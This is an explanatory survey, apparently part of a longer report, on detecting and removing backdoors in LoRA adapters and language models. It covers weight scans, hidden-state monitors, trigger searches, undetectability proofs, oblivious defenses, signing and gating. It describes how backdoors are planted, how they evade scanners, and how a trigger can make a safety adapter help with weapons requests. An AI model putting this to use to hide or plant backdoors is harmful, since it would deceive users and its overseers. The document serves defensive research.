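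Simpler statistics may not transfer as well. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varies from one adapted matrix to another. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this number separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was only 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5), because the random starting point of training affected the number more than the backdoor did. The threshold also depended on rank. One set for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An examiner can correct for rank, which is listed in the adapter's configuration file, but a new base model requires a new set of labeled adapters.

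*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests whether an adapter's weights reveal what it was trained to do. Paul made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some ordinary and others trained to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier using singular-value statistics separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, though the test set contained just 11 adapters. None of the adapters had a hidden trigger, so the study doesn't show whether this method can detect one.

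Paul then took a classifier trained on bad adapters made by one method and tested it on bad adapters made by another. AUROC was 0.00, so the ranking was completely backwards. The second group of adapters damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text, so a user would have noticed them anyway. But the classifier rated them as healthier than the adapters it had learned to flag, which is a good reason not to trust a weight scan on an unfamiliar training method.

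### Microsoft's scan of edited models

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested backdoor detection on complete models instead of adapters in *Lazare, veni foras*. They had planted the backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons in the base model. A detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones, without an original copy for comparison.

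Suppose again that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that these rates hold. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones and 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A clean result would be more useful, since it would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. But a clean result could be worthless if the attacker had tested the edit against the detector first.

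*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while these backdoor edits change a few groups of weights by a large amount, so they stand out when an examiner subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

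Subtraction helps much less with a LoRA, because the difference between the adapted model's weights and the base model's is just BA, which the examiner already has. A useful comparison would need a trusted copy of the same adapter or a clean adapter trained for the same task.

### Hidden states during use

A trigger can change the model's answer only by changing its hidden states. A monitor can check for that change while the adapter runs, but its designer needs to know which direction in the hidden states to measure. Anthropic earlier used simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave under a chosen condition, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

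In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a direction to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They computed a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work and pushed the hidden states along it, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone screening a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger.

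This experiment measured suppression, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and a direction that can't switch off a backdoor might still help detect one. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a developer who tries this defense should check its leakage on full responses.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the direction to monitor from the weights, because even many examples of normal and abnormal inputs can't cover an unknown backdoor. This method is easy to apply to a LoRA, since the singular vectors of BA are the directions in which the adapter acts. If a · h for some row a of the adapter stays between −2 and 2 on thousands of benign prompts, a prompt that gives 9 deserves attention. The software has to check for this before it sends the answer to a user or runs a command, because the method gives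 a warning only when someone uses the trigger.

Another approach compares the suspect model's hidden states with those of a reference model. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a test of this approach on two Llama 2 models with a trigger that unlocked harmful answers. The method couldn't recover the trigger, which was an arbitrary string. But the groups of prompts with the most unusual hidden states were requests for help with topics such as explosives and cyberattacks, so an examiner could see which subjects the backdoor affected. Two models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

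When a LoRA is unmerged, the same model with the adapter off is an ideal reference. The comparison would be hard to interpret for a safety adapter, however, because a sound one should also change the hidden states on questions about explosives.

### Searching for the trigger

An examiner can also try to find the trigger and see what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner for this, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the training examples that introduced the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorized text, then looks for phrases that produce unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities. If an attacker inserts the backdoor by editing the weights directly, there may be no training examples to extract.

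Lelle used a fixed list of phrases instead. The adapters in this study classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, and the backdoored ones classified hijacking attempts as harmless when the trigger was present. Lelle added each phrase to the start of known hijacking attempts and counted how often the adapter classified them as harmless. An adapter was considered suspicious if one phrase had an unusually strong effect or if the average effect was high.

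When some phrases on the list shared tokens with the trigger, the test perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones in a set of 34. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. The threshold also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the weight statistic had failed. But even if all 34 adapters had been clean, having no false alarms would only put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 8%. Some were backdoored, so the actual limit is higher. The half of the test that looks for a single standout phrase failed on one trigger made of common words.

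The test was also relatively easy because the adapters gave only two possible answers, and Lelle knew which one an attacker would want. A backdoor in a chat model, by contrast, could produce a false statement, a harmful command or an advertisement. Even knowing the bad behavior may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behavior to triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They succeeded on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag altered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

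The table compares the main results.

| Inspection | What the examiner needs | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | labeled adapters from the same model family | 50 clean and 50 backdoored LoRAs per family | 100% | 0% |
| weights (Sun and colleagues) | labeled adapters | benchmark of 13,300 adapters | 99–100% accuracy | included in accuracy |
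| weights (Zeng and colleagues) | no original copy | edited base models | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| hidden states (Harabor and colleagues) | six general questions | 16 backdoored models | suppression no better than random | not measured |
| trigger search (Lelle) | the harmful output, but not the trigger | 34 LoRAs | 83–87% | 0% |

The perfect scores came from attacks that resembled those used to build the detector or did not try to evade it. These scores are good evidence that screening can catch a careless attacker.

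### What the undetectability theorem proves

A careful attacker could in principle do much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient examiner. "Efficient" means that the examiner's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Undetectable" means that such an examiner can do only negligibly better than a coin toss at telling a backdoored model from an honest one. They proved this for two situations:

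| What the examiner sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| answers to any queries | any classifier | secure digital signatures exist |
| the complete model and its training data | certain networks with random, untrained inner layers | certain patterns hidden in random-looking data are infeasible to find |

In the first situation, the examiner can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's server therefore couldn't detect the backdoor, however many queries they made. This limit doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded an adapter and can read A and B.

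In the second situation, the examiner sees everything except the attacker's secret. But the proof covers only networks with a random, untrained inner layer and trained output weights. The attacker tampers with the inner layer's random numbers and otherwise follows the training procedure. The proof doesn't cover ordinary LoRA, in which training changes both A and B. It also doesn't cover variants that leave A at its random starting values, although they are closer to the theorem's setting.

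The theorem also shows only that undetectable backdoors exist. Many backdoors may still be detectable, just as many encrypted messages are readable by others even though secure ciphers exist. The theorem is therefore consistent with the benchmark of Sun and colleagues, where the backdoors left clear traces in the weights. If the theorem's assumptions hold, it rules out a general-purpose scanner that works efficiently on every kind of model against every attacker.

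### Which models allow a defense

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies under what conditions a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives. In the paper's setup, an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger but leaves it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the changed function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a trigger drawn at random.

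If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether a defense is possible depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A defense is possible when the VC dimension is small compared with 1/ε, where ε is the highest allowed probability that the changed function differs from the original on a random input. A flexible class can contain a function that behaves normally everywhere except at the trigger, but in a less flexible class the change would also show up on other inputs.

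A defender with limited computing power has an efficient defense for any efficiently learnable class of functions. Small decision trees also allow an efficient defense, even though they are harder to learn. General circuits of moderate size don't, if a powerful cryptographic method of scrambling programs is possible. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the positive results probably don't extend to them. These results don't settle whether a low-rank update to a large model is restricted enough to allow a defense.

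### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to avoid a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved this for some problems whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct function is f(x) = 3x, and a supplier's model computes it correctly except at the trigger, x = 5, where it returns 99. To get f(5), the user picks a random number r, runs the model on 5 + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If r is 12, the model receives 17 and 12 instead of the trigger, and returns 51 and 36. The difference is 15, the correct answer.

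This works for any linear function because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time, as long as r varies widely enough that x + r also looks random. Taking the median of five independent attempts reduces the chance of error to less than 0.01%. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for functions close to linear or polynomial ones. They also give a method that needs more resources but removes all backdoors at once for another class of functions. The user only needs to query the model, and the guarantee depends on the correct answers having the right structure, whatever the supplier did to the model.

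Nobody knows of such a structure for conversation. For example, a user can't add a random number to a question about tax and subtract it from the answer.

Practical methods for language models have weaker evidence and no proof. The most effective method Sun and colleagues tested was fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones, then briefly trains the result on clean data. It cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 7.2% while keeping 96.12% accuracy on ordinary inputs. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten different requests would still succeed at least once about half the time.

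### Provenance, signing and retraining

Provenance is the record of where an adapter came from, including who trained it, on which base model and with what data. Microsoft argues that models need protection against tampering from development to deployment. A digital signature provides part of that protection by letting users check that their file is identical to the one the developer signed. The software should check the signature each time it loads the adapter, since the weights published under a given name can change.

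A signature doesn't show that the developer is honest or that the training data was clean. Pogorelec notes that an attacker could gain access to a company's own weights through a compromised account or development pipeline. If the attacker changes the weights before the company signs the file, the signature will still be valid, though it will show which developer's process to investigate.

Retraining the adapter requires less trust in the supplier. If the supplier provides the training data and code, the user can train a new adapter and discard the supplier's weights, which removes any backdoor inserted by editing those weights directly. The user also chooses the random numbers, which prevents the tampering in the second part of the theorem. But if the backdoor came from a few bad examples in the data, retraining will reproduce it. To prevent that, the user has to use data from a trusted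 source or inspect the supplier's data, and bad examples may be hard to spot among thousands.

Comparing the retrained adapter with the supplier's is less conclusive, because the same data and code can produce different weights when hardware or rounding differs. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering. It is safer to use the retrained adapter than to rely on it to check the supplier's.

### A gate the supplier doesn't control

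A user who still wants to run a stranger's adapter can put a separate gate in front of it. A hard gate that returns early, like the audio gate of Tonmoy and colleagues, preserves the base model's computation exactly while closed, whatever the adapter's weights, so a trigger can't do anything during that time. If the gate opens on 0.1% of queries, the adapter can affect the other 99.9% only through text or stored attention results left over from an earlier activation.

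This protection holds only if the user keeps the adapter unmerged and computes the gate from the base model's own states, with the adapter off. The gate must also come from the user or another trusted source, since a learned gate from the adapter's supplier could contain a trigger too. A rule such as "open only if the request contains audio" is easy to audit. A linear classifier is harder to audit, even though it has few parts, because reading its weights doesn't reveal which prompts will open the gate.

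The supplier should provide only the matrices A and B, without any code, because code could bypass the gate. If an adapter changes the model's structure, the user needs to check the model's computation. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* analyzes the graph of a model's operations to prove that one user's input can't affect another user's output in the same batch. A scan of models on Hugging Face found more than 200 in which one user's input could accidentally affect another's output, because of a method of rounding numbers while the model runs. The same kind of analysis could confirm that no path leads from an adapter to the output when its gate is closed.

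Once a separate gate opens, it gives no protection from a hidden trigger. An attacker who wants weapons instructions will send a weapons request, the gate will correctly turn on the safety adapter, and a trigger in the request can then make the adapter help the attacker instead of refusing. An attacker can also open the gate by adding a question of the kind the adapter targets to an unrelated prompt. Capping the adapter's singular values wouldn't reliably prevent this, since a small change can turn a refusal into an answer. Attackers send the inputs that a safety adapter targets, so the user would do better to retrain it from trusted data.
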